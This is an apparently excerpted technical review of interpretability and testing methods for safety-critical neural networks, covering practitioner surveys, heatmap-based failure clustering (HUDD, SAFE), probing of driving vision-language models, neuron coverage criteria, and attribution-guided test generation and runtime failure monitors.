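The respondents to the 2026 survey had similar aims. Twenty of the 34 wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model (they could choose several answers). Only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Increasing trust is a questionable aim for safety work, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation can also increase trust.

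In interviews by Fresz and colleagues, one expert said explanations had revealed errors in an image application, and another said they had revealed bias in a text application. But most of the interviewees' organisations hadn't made explanation methods part of standard development, partly because they saw too little value to justify the cost, especially in projects for outside clients.

The four researchers in the maintenance study seem to have worked largely without interpretability tools. They named Comet ML and Weights & Biases, which record and plot training runs, and a testing tool called Checklist. SHAP appears in the paper only in an invented scenario. When these tools fell short, participants used print statements, data logs and small tests. One wrote scripts that record the details of every failure in a table, and another asked ChatGPT to write debugging code and refined it through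 further prompts.

These simpler methods can find serious faults. One participant noticed that a model was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, then collected more examples and retrained it. This fault could be found without a heatmap, just by looking at which inputs the model got wrong. A fair assessment of an interpretability tool should therefore compare it with this kind of error analysis, which takes little effort.

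### What researchers on automated driving publish

Interviews with engineers at car makers would be more informative, but the research literature gives some idea of which methods are available to them. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, searched three databases in September 2023 and selected 84 publications. They sorted the methods into five categories:

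| Category | What the method does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary explanations | Show heatmaps, attention scores or other information about how the model reached its output | 35 |
| Interpretable design | Build the driving model itself so that people can follow it | 22 |
| Interpretable monitoring | Check another model's output with a model that people can follow | 13 |
| Surrogate models | Approximate an opaque model with a simpler one | 10 |
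| Interpretable safety validation | Generate or extract scenarios for testing | 5 |

The entries total 85, one more than the number of publications. Attention scores are weights that some networks compute to set how much they use each part of the input. At least seven of the publications use Grad-CAM, and at least three use Shapley values.

The most common category is one of the weakest as safety evidence. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that heatmaps can be fragile and that attention scores may look plausible without being faithful, and they say that evaluations of such methods are usually cursory. Only seven entries in the review list a study with users, none of them for auxiliary explanations. Safety validation, which is closest to the work of a test engineer, has the fewest entries. The counts cover only published research, so a method that appears in many papers may not be used in any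 manufacturer's safety case.

### How engineers choose and check explanations

Engineers choose methods more for convenience than for proof that they work. Of the 34 survey respondents, 18 chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because of rigorous research and testing. Twenty-four used attribution methods, and they named 16 different ones. The engineers interviewed by Fresz and colleagues often used SHAP because it is open source and easy to run, although they knew the published criticism and doubted its reliability. Companies also sell ready-made validation software. One Keysight Technologies product is supposed to explain model decisions and uncover hidden correlations, but the announcement in Help Net Security's *Keysight empowers engineering teams to build trustworthy AI systems* contains no evidence that it works.

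Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked how respondents had evaluated the correctness of their explanations, again allowing several answers:

| Check | Respondents out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Carried out sanity checks relevant to the problem | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 |
| Carried out a user study | 4 |
| Made no check, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 |
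| Made no check and was unsure | 3 |

The most common check is poorly suited to finding faults because it measures whether a heatmap matches people's expectations, not whether it reflects what the network does. If a network detects runways by their approach lights, an expert might reject a faithful heatmap that highlights the lights and accept an unfaithful one that highlights the runway. When the expert and the heatmap disagree, the engineer needs a further test, such as removing the lights from the image.

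One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. Before launch, its clients' risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to make sure that the model used the features a human would use. The organisation had also tried LIME, which explains an output by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs, but found that its explanations didn't match human intuition. The organisation may have been right to distrust LIME, since other research had found that LIME's explanations vary with the random samples it draws. But a faithful explanation of a faulty model would also conflict with intuition.

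User studies can show that people understand an explanation or work better with it, but they can't show that it is faithful to the network, because the participants can't see what the network computes. Of the listed checks, quantitative metrics come closest to testing faithfulness directly, but only about a third of the respondents used one.

Researchers report such tests more often in their papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify the claims in 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences. In 56% of the papers, the researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness experimentally. (The model's answers matched human answers in 88% of a sample of 25.) Moshkovitz and colleagues believe practitioners ignore the available metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about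 it, and some respondents may not have known which metric to use.

Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied. Fifteen of the 34 felt that explanations had helped them significantly and another 11 moderately, although 15 respondents also said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Both answers make sense if people got ideas from explanations and then confirmed them on data. They would also make sense if people trusted explanations too readily, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

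The nine respondents who used only interpretable models were even more positive, with seven reporting significant help. They could read the model itself, so they didn't need to ask whether a separate explanation was faithful to it. But nine is a small sample, and nobody knows how to build a large language model that can be read this way.

### Where the tools disappoint

Apart from checking quality, the most common difficulty in the 2026 survey was understanding the results or explaining them to end users, which 15 of the 34 mentioned. Thirteen had trouble fitting the methods into their existing work, ten lacked computing resources or data, and nine didn't know how to set the method's parameters.

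In the interviews, certification experts described projects that failed because the explanations were too complex for their users, or because the specialists who should have examined them had no time. Other projects stalled when a tool showed a correlation and nobody knew enough about the subject to judge it. Some methods gave results that people couldn't reproduce. Different methods can also explain the same decision differently, as in the smoke alarm example, and users may not know which explanation to believe.

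Sensor readings over time caused particular trouble. One expert had obtained useful explanations for images but not for time series. Another had tested methods that couldn't detect features in the frequency domain. This matters in factories, for example, where engineers may detect a worn bearing by the frequency of its vibration. An engineer could have accurate scores for individual moments in the recording and still not know that the network was responding to a frequency.

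The researchers in the maintenance study mainly wanted more help finding the causes of problems and fixing them. One suggested that a tool should respond to a rising test error with specific advice, such as lowering the learning rate or adding data. Others doubted that a single tool could test, debug and repair networks, because it would have to make many assumptions that new data might violate.

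### What the certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues summarised how much impact each of their 15 experts expected explanation methods to have on certification: low for three, low to medium for three, medium for eight and medium to high for one. Nobody expected a high impact. All five experts who actively researched explanation methods expected at least a medium impact, compared with four of the other ten. This difference may be chance with so few people, but it is a reason not to treat the ratings as neutral forecasts.

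The more favourable experts argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects early should be part of it, alongside testing, formal verification and human inspectors. The sceptics thought that performance thresholds would matter more, or that explanations of complex systems could never be robust and complete enough. Almost all the experts doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. Fresz and colleagues conclude that explanation methods can help with certification but can't assure safety by themselves. They don't expect more interviews with similar experts to change their findings, though an independently recruited sample might.

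One expert named two assumptions that help people certify conventional software: that a result for one input also holds for a class of similar inputs, and that a competent programmer's code won't fail in completely unpredictable ways. Neither assumption is easy to apply to a neural network, because testers can't readily tell which inputs it treats alike and nobody programmed its decisions explicitly.

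Two other experts pointed out that the explanations themselves can be wrong. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and they assume that the evidence is correct. But a manufacturer can submit a heatmap in good faith that misrepresents the network. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. The manufacturer could guarantee that its explanations are correct, which they consider hardly possible with current methods. Otherwise, certifiers would have to examine how each explanation was produced, which would require detailed knowledge of the methods.

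## Sorting test failures by cause with heatmaps

When a network fails thousands of tests, engineers have too many heatmaps to inspect one by one. The company with the smile detector had the same problem and found no useful way to combine its heatmaps. A gaze detector under development at IEE, a Luxembourg supplier of car sensors, misclassified 5,371 images in one test set. At a minute per heatmap, an engineer would need about 90 hours to look at them all, and would still have to work out what the images had in common.

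Sorting test failures by cause is necessary even when the average score is good. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require developers to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe, and a rare situation barely affects the average. For example, few of the gaze detector's test images show a head turned almost fully to one side, so the network could fail on all of them and still score well.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method developed with IEE. HUDD groups the images the network failed on by the similarity of their heatmaps, so that an engineer needs to look at only a few images from each group.

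### Passing relevance backwards

HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method treats the score of the chosen output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. A neuron i in the lower layer receives

$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_h z_{hl}}\,R_l, \qquad z_{il} = a_i\,w_{il}^{+}$$

Here R_l is the relevance of neuron l in the layer above, a_i is the activation of neuron i, and w⁺ is the weight between the two neurons if it is positive and zero otherwise. The index h runs over all neurons in the lower layer. Each upper neuron therefore divides its relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed. This rule is for ordinary linear layers, and other types of layer need their own versions.

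Suppose an upper neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and receives signals from two lower neurons with activations 2 and 1, through weights 3 and 2. The contributions are 6 and 2, so the lower neurons receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, or 0.6 and 0.2. This rule counts negative weights as zero, so the scores leave out evidence against the decision. If the second weight were −2, the first neuron would receive the whole 0.8.

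When the relevance reaches the pixels, it forms an ordinary heatmap. HUDD instead uses the relevance scores from intermediate layers, which Fahmy and colleagues call internal heatmaps. They expected these layers to ignore irrelevant details such as the background. Most of their case studies used AlexNet, an older image network. Its eighth layer has 256 activation maps with 169 positions each, so an internal heatmap for that layer is a table of 43,264 numbers.

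### From heatmaps to clusters

HUDD rescales the scores in each layer to a common range and computes the Euclidean distance between the internal heatmaps of each pair of failed images. The gaze detector's failures form about 14.4 million pairs.

Hierarchical clustering then starts with every image in its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation within clusters. To decide how many clusters to keep, HUDD computes the average distance between images in the same cluster, adjusted for cluster size. This distance falls as the number of clusters grows, and HUDD chooses the number beyond which more clusters would reduce it only slightly.

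The program repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the smallest adjusted distance. Distances tend to be larger in layers with more neurons, so the choice may partly reflect a layer's size.

An engineer then inspects a few images from each cluster. For the gaze detector, some clusters contained eyes whose pupils were barely visible. In others, the gaze was close to the boundary between two classes, such as "top centre" and "top right". One cluster consisted of eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. More training images may help near the boundaries, but eyes looking straight ahead require an additional output class. Some of the barely visible pupils came from unlikely face positions, which engineers would have to correct in the simulator that produced the images.

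For retraining, engineers collect a large set of new, unlabelled images. HUDD assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar failed image, until that cluster reaches its quota. In the experiments, the quotas added up to about 30% of the number of failed test images and were divided among the clusters in proportion to their size. For the gaze detector, HUDD selected 1,615 of 72,500 new images, and only these needed labels. It then duplicated images from the smaller clusters until all clusters were the same size, so that rare failures counted as much as common ones, and retrained the network on the original data and the selected images.

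### Results on six networks

Four of the networks came from IEE projects and used simulated images. The other two, for traffic signs and for eyeglasses, used photographs. The table compares retraining with HUDD to the better of two baselines, both of which used new images selected at random.

| Network | Failed test images | Clusters | Accuracy before | Better baseline | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
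| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

With five images per cluster, an engineer would inspect between 1.5% (gaze direction) and 23% (facial landmarks) of the failures. This would greatly reduce the engineer's work if the clusters are meaningful.

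To check whether the images in a cluster fail for the same reason, Fahmy and colleagues used the simulators' records of properties such as head angle, eye opening and lighting. If they do, at least one of these properties should vary much less within the cluster than among all failures. In every cluster for gaze direction and head pose, the variance of at least one property was lower by half or more. The same was true of 96% of the clusters for facial landmarks, but only 57% of those for open or closed eyes.

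They also listed values at which they expected errors, such as the boundaries between classes. In 87% of the gaze clusters, 57% of the eye-opening clusters and 88% of the head-pose clusters, a property with reduced variance had an average close to one of these values. But the test was lenient. The boundaries between gaze classes are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of one counted as close, so half of all possible gaze angles would pass.

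Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but little of this gain came from the heatmaps. The baselines used the same number of newly labelled images, and HUDD beat the better one by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, with the largest lead on the network that detects whether eyes are open or closed. On the gaze detector, HUDD led the better baseline by only 0.4 points, although retraining on randomly chosen images slightly lowered that network's accuracy.

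Even HUDD's small advantage may be inflated, because Fahmy and colleagues measured accuracy on the same test set whose failures HUDD had used to select new images, while the random baselines had no such guidance. Anyone using the improvement as evidence for certification would need to confirm it on a fresh test set.

### Grouping failures without looking inside the network

HUDD needs access to the network's internal activations, which a carmaker may not have if it buys the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a successor, SAFE, which needs only the images on which the network failed.

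SAFE passes each failed image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It records 512 numbers that describe the image and reduces them to 256. SAFE then groups the images with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where many images lie close together. DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, and it leaves images in sparse regions unclustered.

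SAFE produced better clusters than HUDD on most measures. Its clusters covered a median of 92% of the listed error-prone values for gaze direction (71% for HUDD), 64% for open or closed eyes (50% for HUDD) and 80% for head pose (60% for HUDD). Networks retrained with SAFE were between 0.1 and 3.9 percentage points more accurate than those retrained with HUDD. SAFE took at most three and a half minutes to extract its image features, whereas HUDD needed 16 to 65 minutes to compute heatmaps. For the gaze detector, the heatmaps took up more than 1,000 times as much memory as SAFE's features.

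In one experiment, 19 doctoral students looked at images from SAFE's clusters and chose, from a prepared list, descriptions of what the images had in common. When shown five images, 89% chose a correct description, compared with 74% when shown 15, though the difference may be chance in such a small group. Choosing from a list is easier than noticing an unexpected problem without one, as an engineer on a real project must do.

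SAFE takes its features from a different network, so it doesn't explain how the failing network works. Its success suggests that much of HUDD's benefit came from grouping similar failures rather than from interpretability. But the two methods used different clustering algorithms, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the algorithm.

### Heatmaps against plain image features

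Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 combinations of image features, methods for compressing them, and clustering algorithms in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. The features included HUDD's internal heatmaps, ordinary pixel heatmaps, and the outputs of four networks trained on ImageNet. They tested the combinations on six networks for cars, including one that detects unattended children and one that predicts steering angles.

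Nobody knows all the true causes of a network's failures, so Attaoui and colleagues created failures with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They darkened, blurred or shrank images, added noise, drew masks or sunglasses on faces, and placed unfamiliar objects such as a washing machine on a car's back seat.

They measured purity, the largest share of a cluster's images that have the same planted cause, and coverage, the share of planted causes that account for at least 90% of some cluster. The following averages are for combinations that differ only in their features. Each reduces the features to two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps similar images close together, and then clusters the images with DBSCAN.

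| Features | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal heatmaps (HUDD) | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Pixel heatmaps | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| Xception | 88.8% | 90.0% |

On these figures, plain image features are far better. Attaoui and colleagues offer a convincing reason. A heatmap mainly shows where the important pixels are, while blur, darkness and noise affect the whole image. Two blurred faces may have different heatmaps if a shadow falls on the mouth in one and on the eyes in the other.

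The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper contains conflicting results for heatmaps. In a later summary of three of the networks, the combination with internal heatmaps has a purity of 99% and a coverage of 96% on the planted causes, but the detailed results for the same networks average about 66% and 75%. Attaoui and colleagues don't explain the difference. According to the summary, heatmaps almost match VGG-16 when all causes are equally common, but have lower coverage when some are rare (68% against 93%).

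On failures that the networks already had, internal heatmaps produced the purest clusters of all 99 combinations, with 92% purity compared with 87% for VGG-16. But the heatmap clusters covered only 91% of the known causes, while the VGG-16 clusters covered all of them, under a looser definition of coverage. Attaoui and colleagues prefer VGG-16 because overlooking a dangerous situation is worse than having a few stray images in a cluster, which is a sensible priority for safety work.

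The planted causes also favoured image features, because all of them were visible changes to the picture. Heatmaps might do better when a network relies on a shortcut. Suppose a network recognises runways by their approach lights, and so reports runways at harbours, car parks and motorways. Image features would probably sort these errors by scenery, whereas faithful heatmaps would highlight the lights in every image. The study included no such fault, and experiments described later show that some heatmap methods aren't faithful.

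Among the best combinations, the one with VGG-16 covered all the planted causes that made up a large share of the failures, but only 85% of the less common ones. No combination performed well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures. The VGG-16 combination also produced 174 clusters for 28 detected causes, about six per cause, so engineers would see the same problem repeatedly. Another clustering algorithm produced only 19 clusters but missed 12 of the 29 planted causes.

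### Why a shared feature may not be the cause

The images in a cluster have something in common, but it may not be what caused the errors, even though Fahmy and colleagues call their groups "root cause clusters". Two of the head-pose clusters consisted of faces with visible white teeth. The training images showed no teeth, so Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the teeth may have confused the network. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have rendered the same heads with closed mouths and checked whether the errors disappeared.

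The clusters contain only failures, so a feature shared by the images in a cluster may not be what caused the failures. If the network had also classified 500 images with visible teeth correctly, teeth alone couldn't explain the errors. An engineer should therefore compare how often the network fails on images with and without the suspected feature.

Clustering can also miss a cause that all the failures share. The head-pose network was trained on six simulated faces and tested on a seventh. Its accuracy was 94% on the training images and 44% on the test images. The unfamiliar face is an obvious likely cause, and Fahmy and colleagues mention it as a reason for the low score, but it doesn't distinguish the clusters because it appears in all of them. Adding images of two more faces to the training data raised the accuracy by more than 22 points, even when the images were chosen at random. This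 suggests that the network needed more varied faces, which an engineer could have guessed from the description of the data without heatmaps.

Retraining might have tested the suspected causes, but the published results give accuracy only for the whole test set, not for each cluster. A network can improve overall while one dangerous type of failure remains. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge in the SAFE paper that their method doesn't automatically determine the cause of the failures.

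SEDE, another tool from the same group, makes the suspicions easier to test. Attaoui and colleagues describe how it starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs and searches for simulator settings that produce similar images. A second program then summarises these settings as rules, such as a range of head angles. An engineer can use such a rule to change only the head angle and see whether the network's output changes. In Pearl's hierarchy, this moves from association to intervention. The result still depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real world.

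### Information that is missing or unused

HUDD (2020) and SAFE (2022) were tested on networks that each did one narrow task. Researchers are now also trying out vision-language models for driving, which answer questions about images in words. In these models, a vision encoder analyses the image, a projector converts the result into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. When the answer is wrong, any of the three parts could have caused the error, and a cluster of failed images doesn't show which one did.

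In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used probes to locate the problem. They studied five models, one of them in two versions, all with fewer than four billion parameters and small enough for a car's computer. One model had been trained specifically for driving and another for spatial reasoning.

Researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to create sets of images that differed in only one respect. For example, one image showed a street with a pedestrian and another showed the same street without one. Other sets varied the number of pedestrians or traffic barrels, the side of the road on which a pedestrian walked, or the direction in which a bicycle faced. The objects were between 5 and 50 metres from the camera.

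Theodoridis and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations at each layer. By comparing the probes with the models' answers, they distinguished "perceptual failures", in which the probe can't extract the information needed for the answer, from "cognitive failures", in which the probe extracts it but the model still answers incorrectly.

In all the models, probes could detect an object's presence from the middle of the vision encoder to the end of the language model. None of the models had a direct linear code for which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing. In some cases, especially at short distances, the arrangement of activations across the image still contained this information. Probes could recover it when the researchers averaged activations separately for the left and right parts of the image, because averaging over the whole image discards position.

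Even the presence of an object became harder to read as the distance increased. This matters for driving because a car has to react to a pedestrian from much more than five metres away.

Knowing which of the two types of failure occurred helps engineers choose a repair. If information about a distant pedestrian can't be read from the vision encoder, training the language model to answer better is unlikely to help, and engineers might try a higher image resolution or a different encoder. If the information reaches the last layer, they could focus on how the language model uses it. Engineers can't tell the two failures apart with an ordinary heatmap, because it may highlight the pedestrian in both cases.

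But a probe can fail even when the model has the information. The model may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or the averaging may have removed it. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that this matters less at the very end of the model, where only a linear step remains before the model chooses a word. Information that isn't linearly readable there can't affect the answer.

For most of the tasks, each probe learned from 400 simulated images per class, all with the object at the same distance, while the model answered without this training. Some "cognitive failures" may therefore reflect the probe's extra training. Engineers could check this by giving the model the same training images and seeing whether its answers become as accurate as the probe's.

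## Using network internals to create tests and predict failures

An engineer has to interpret HUDD's clusters and the results of the probes on driving models. Other tools pass the network's internal signal to a program, which uses it to check whether a set of tests is sufficient, choose the next input to try, or warn a driver.

### Neuron coverage

Because a single input can complete a network's structural coverage, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting active neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test:

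$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here T is the set of tests, N the set of neurons and t the threshold.

In a small network used by Huang and colleagues, for example, the first hidden layer has three neurons, which receive 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0, the test (1, 0) activates only the first neuron, so coverage of this layer is one third. Adding the test (0, 1) also activates the third neuron, which raises coverage to two thirds. No further test can raise it, because the second neuron's input, −2x₂, is never positive.

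Pei and colleagues motivated the measure by analogy with code coverage. Tests can't reveal a faulty statement that they never execute, and they may miss an error that depends on neurons they never activate. In most of the systems they tested, one random input covered 100% of the code but less than 10% of the neurons. They imagine a classifier that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both strongly active, as they might be for a photograph of a clown. But tests can cover both neurons without revealing this error, because a photograph of an ordinary nose and another of a red car would activate them separately.

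The smoke alarm from the first section shows a more basic problem. Its one hidden unit is active whenever the two readings add up to less than 1. A single test with clean air, (0, 0), covers 100% of the hidden units, so an engineer who relied on coverage could stop before checking that smoke sets off the alarm.

DeepXplore found errors by altering an input until several networks trained for the same task disagreed, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier inputs had not. Disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that such results probably came more from deliberately searching for errors than from high coverage.

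Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this more directly. They started with two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error, and added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage. This gave them 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images. They then correlated coverage with three qualities of the tests, in 64 comparisons each:

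| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Success in causing errors | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over the predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

Some loss was to be expected, since the added term and the attack both have to work within the same small change to the image. The experiment therefore shows that coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but not that it contains no information, a distinction Harel-Canada and colleagues also draw. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes similar results by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven generator. The networks' quality did not rise along with coverage, and an ordinary gradient-based attack worked better than the generator.

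### Surprise adequacy and the criteria that followed

In 2019 Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual a network's activations are on a test input compared with its activations on the training data. The idea, according to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is that a good test suite should be surprising relative to the training set. One version estimates how likely the new activations are, given those from training, and others measure how far the new activations are from the training ones. Suppose a neuron's activation on the training images averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A test image that produces 2.1 is ordinary, while one that produces 4 is four standard deviations above the average. The actual methods compare many neurons at once. Surprise coverage measures how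 much of the range from ordinary to very surprising a set of tests covers.

Surprise is more relevant to testing than neuron coverage, because networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. But an image of pure static also gets a high surprise score, even though a runway detector doesn't need to handle it. Surprise also doesn't reveal shortcuts, such as relying on the approach lights, because test images that share the shortcut with the training data get low surprise scores.

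Researchers then proposed many variants. The one closest to interpretability is probably importance-driven coverage, which Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues presented in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020). It identifies the parts of a network that matter most, then measures how varied the tests are with respect to those parts. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues released a tool that measures coverage under six criteria, including an adaptation of modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software.

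Yuan and colleagues proposed a leading recent criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), in 2023. It measures how widely neurons' activations vary and how they vary together, without using thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. In their example with one neuron, two tests with activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, while starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5. In experiments on real networks, test order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so an engineer can't use it to judge what share of the work is done.

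Kim and Yoo, who helped invent surprise adequacy, co-wrote this critique and still want better criteria. Work based on the original analogy also continues. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) is based on the idea that executing more of a program makes testers more likely to find its faults. Other researchers measure coverage of inputs instead of neurons. Kim and colleagues mention input domain coverage, which measures how many combinations of learned image features the tests contain and correlates strongly with fault detection. For now, a coverage score may help an engineer notice a gap in the tests, but no percentage is accepted as a sign that a network has been tested enough.

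### Choosing where to change an input

Attribution scores are more useful for generating tests. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide which part of an input to change. It represents a handwritten digit as a curve through control points, a road as a centre line through control points, and a film review as a list of words. Changing the control points or words, rather than individual pixels, tends to produce another plausible digit, road or review.

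For a digit, the program computes a heatmap and assigns each pixel to a nearby control point. Each control point k then receives a weight:

$$w_k = \sum_i \frac{H(p_i)}{\max(1, d_i)}$$

H(pᵢ) is the heatmap value of pixel i, and dᵢ is its distance from the control point. Two pixels with values of 0.9 and 0.6, at distances of 3 and 1, would contribute 0.3 and 0.6. The program picks a control point at random, favouring those with high weights, and moves it towards the centre of the heat around it. It then redraws the digit and runs the network again. It repeats these steps until the network gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out.

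Roads need a different procedure because the network processes a stream of camera images. XMutant measures how much the heatmap changes from one image to the next and favours the section of road where it changes most. It bends that section left or right and reruns the simulation. The network fails if the car leaves the road.

Chen and colleagues compared XMutant with DeepJanus, which makes the same kinds of change but chooses them at random. They used 174 reviews, 1,977 digits and 55 roads, all of which the networks initially handled correctly. The table gives the share of inputs that each program had turned into failures partway through the budget. The digit results are for moves towards the heat, and the driving results are for bends towards the side with more heat.

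| Method | Reviews, 50 rounds | Digits, 200 rounds | Driving, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided (DeepJanus) | 21% | 15% | 51% |
| SmoothGrad | 41% | 77% | 67% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM++ | not used | 74% | 75% |
| LIME | 60% | not used | not used |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM. No method was best on all three tasks. Integrated Gradients performed best on reviews but worst among the guided methods on the other two tasks, and on driving it was not significantly faster than unguided search. LIME worked well on reviews but was too slow to be practical.

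The advantage of guidance shrinks as the number of rounds grows. After 1,000 rounds, the unguided program had found failures for 70% of the digits, compared with 92% to 99% for the guided versions in the table. After 30 rounds of driving, the figures were 84% for the unguided program and 89% to 95% for the guided versions. The main benefit of guidance is therefore speed, which is valuable when every round requires a driving simulation.

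For digits, most of the gain came from the direction of the change. When XMutant chose the control point from the heatmap but moved it in a random direction, it found failures for only 21% to 27% of the digits after 200 rounds. For roads, the direction made little difference. With Grad-CAM++, bending the road towards the side with less heat produced failures on 87% of roads after ten rounds, compared with 75% in the table, but with only 55 roads, that difference is about seven roads.

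Some of the failures are also doubtful. Ten people looked at misclassified digits from XMutant and recognised about 90% of them as digits, but only about 70% as the original digit. If people read an altered 3 as an 8, the network may be right to call it an 8. DeepJanus did worse on both measures, so the comparison still favours XMutant, but the failure rates for digits are too high. The driving results don't have this weakness, because a car leaving the road is a failure regardless of how people interpret the image.

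### Turning changes in heatmaps into an alarm

Testers can't anticipate every condition on the road, so engineers also want a monitor that warns of a failure while the car is driving. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering errors of the first, and the second network predicted them better from heatmaps than from camera images. That method needs examples of errors to learn from, whereas the monitor in *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) needs only examples of normal driving.

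ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad heatmap for each camera image. In its most successful version, together with one that uses an autoencoder, it then measures the average change between successive heatmaps:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j}|$$

Here h is the heatmap value at position j, and M is the number of positions. If a heatmap with four positions changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), the score is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0)/4, or 0.25. Stocco and colleagues expected an unreliable network's heatmaps to change more from image to image.

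ThirdEye takes the highest score in each second of driving and issues a warning if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of a probability distribution fitted to the scores from normal driving.

The test used DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA, in a driving simulator. The car left the road 349 times. About a third of these failures occurred in rain, snow, fog or darkness, when DAVE-2 had learned only from sunny conditions. The rest came from copies of DAVE-2 with deliberate defects, such as wrong labels in the training data. Stocco and colleagues compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct camera images. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike those from training. The results are averages for warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure:

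| Cause of failure | Failures detected: ThirdEye | Failures detected: SelfOracle | Correct alarms: ThirdEye | Correct alarms: SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 87% | 30% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 98% | 34% | 23% |
| Defective network | 100% | 74% | 69% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 86% | 44% | 31% |

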